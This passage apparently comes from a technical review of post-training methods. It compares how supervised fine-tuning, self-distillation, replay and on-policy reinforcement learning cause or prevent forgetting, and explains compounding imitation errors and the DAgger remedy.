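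These results are consistent with the idea that forward KL preserves modes, because supervised training minimizes forward KL only to the data it receives. If the dataset contains only dogs, the best policy under forward KL draws only dogs. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a model with an old mode and a new one, where training on new data alone drives the old mode's share to zero. The paper's reverse-KL objective keeps the old mode because its target includes that mode. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the direction of KL. A data term like DDRL's can protect only the modes its dataset covers.

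Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy training is needed. They argue that earlier comparisons used settings that made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. In a tool-use experiment, reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on older ones. They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment with Llama 3.1, where *Retaining by Doing* had found the worst forgetting. With gentler settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting.

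That reply weakens the claim that outside data inevitably cause forgetting, but it doesn't remove every advantage of fresh samples. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried many settings and still found a gap. Joshi and colleagues mostly compared supervised training with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes an answer and learns from a copy of itself that can see an expert's answer. SDFT worked well over a wider range of settings, but it could also forget when they chose settings only for performance on the new task.

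Training on rollouts also causes forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* collected the better-scoring answers from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order follows changes in the policy's behavior, so training on later answers can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. A Llama model learning to program could solve 71.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts after training in the original order, and 77.6% after training on shuffled answers. On average, the success rate on each problem fell from its earlier best by 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 points with shuffling. Tang and colleagues' shuffled online data had also worked well for supervised training.

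Replaying material from earlier tasks reduces forgetting, and the model's own outputs may work better for this than outside examples. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model on a series of tasks. Without replay, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. Mixing in the model's own answers to earlier tasks, at 10% of the data, reduced the drop to 0.65 points. At 1%, the drop was 2.29 points, 46% less than with ordinary replay.

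None of these experiments measures reward hacking. Most of the rewards came from checking answers, so the policies had less to exploit than they would with a learned judge of quality.

### Errors that compound

A model that learns only from good human material sees few of the situations its own mistakes create. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave a bound on the damage for a learner that imitates an expert over T steps. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in situations the expert would reach, and each bad step costs at most 1. One early error can lead to unfamiliar situations where every later step goes wrong, so the expected extra cost can be as large as

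T²ε

rather than the Tε that a learner would incur if it recovered immediately. With an error rate of 1% and no recovery, about 11 of 50 steps go wrong on average. Over 200 steps, about 114 do. With immediate recovery, the averages would be 0.5 and 2.

This is a worst case. A language model can often recover from a clumsy sentence, but a wrong assumption early in a proof may invalidate all the steps that follow.

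Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's examples.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each one.
4. Add these answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

If the policy learns these corrections well, its expected cost grows in proportion to T times the cost of recovering from a single mistake. The knowledge still comes from an outside expert, but the policy determines where the expert applies it.

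Several methods in earlier sections partly follow this pattern. LRPO, the face-restoration method, pulls the policy's own unfinished picture toward the real photograph. A person who corrects a model's draft does the same for text, and SDFT replaces the person with a better-informed copy of the model. Human-written openings help less, because the policy seldom practices recovering from its own bad openings. Direct-Align leaves a larger mismatch between training and use, because it trains on noised versions of finished images, whereas in use the model has to denoise its own half-finished pictures.

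Training on a model's own outputs doesn't guarantee that training matches use either. Reinforcement learning for flow models usually adds fresh noise at every denoising step to make the policy explore, while ordinary generation uses noise only at the start. Li and colleagues found that, at the same number of steps, their model kept improving when they tested it with the noisy procedure but stagnated with the ordinary one. For another generator, EDM2, they used the FID reward to learn how to average eight saved versions of the network, without changing how the network itself was trained. This let them generate every training image with the ordinary procedure, and FID improved from 3.74 to 3.52.
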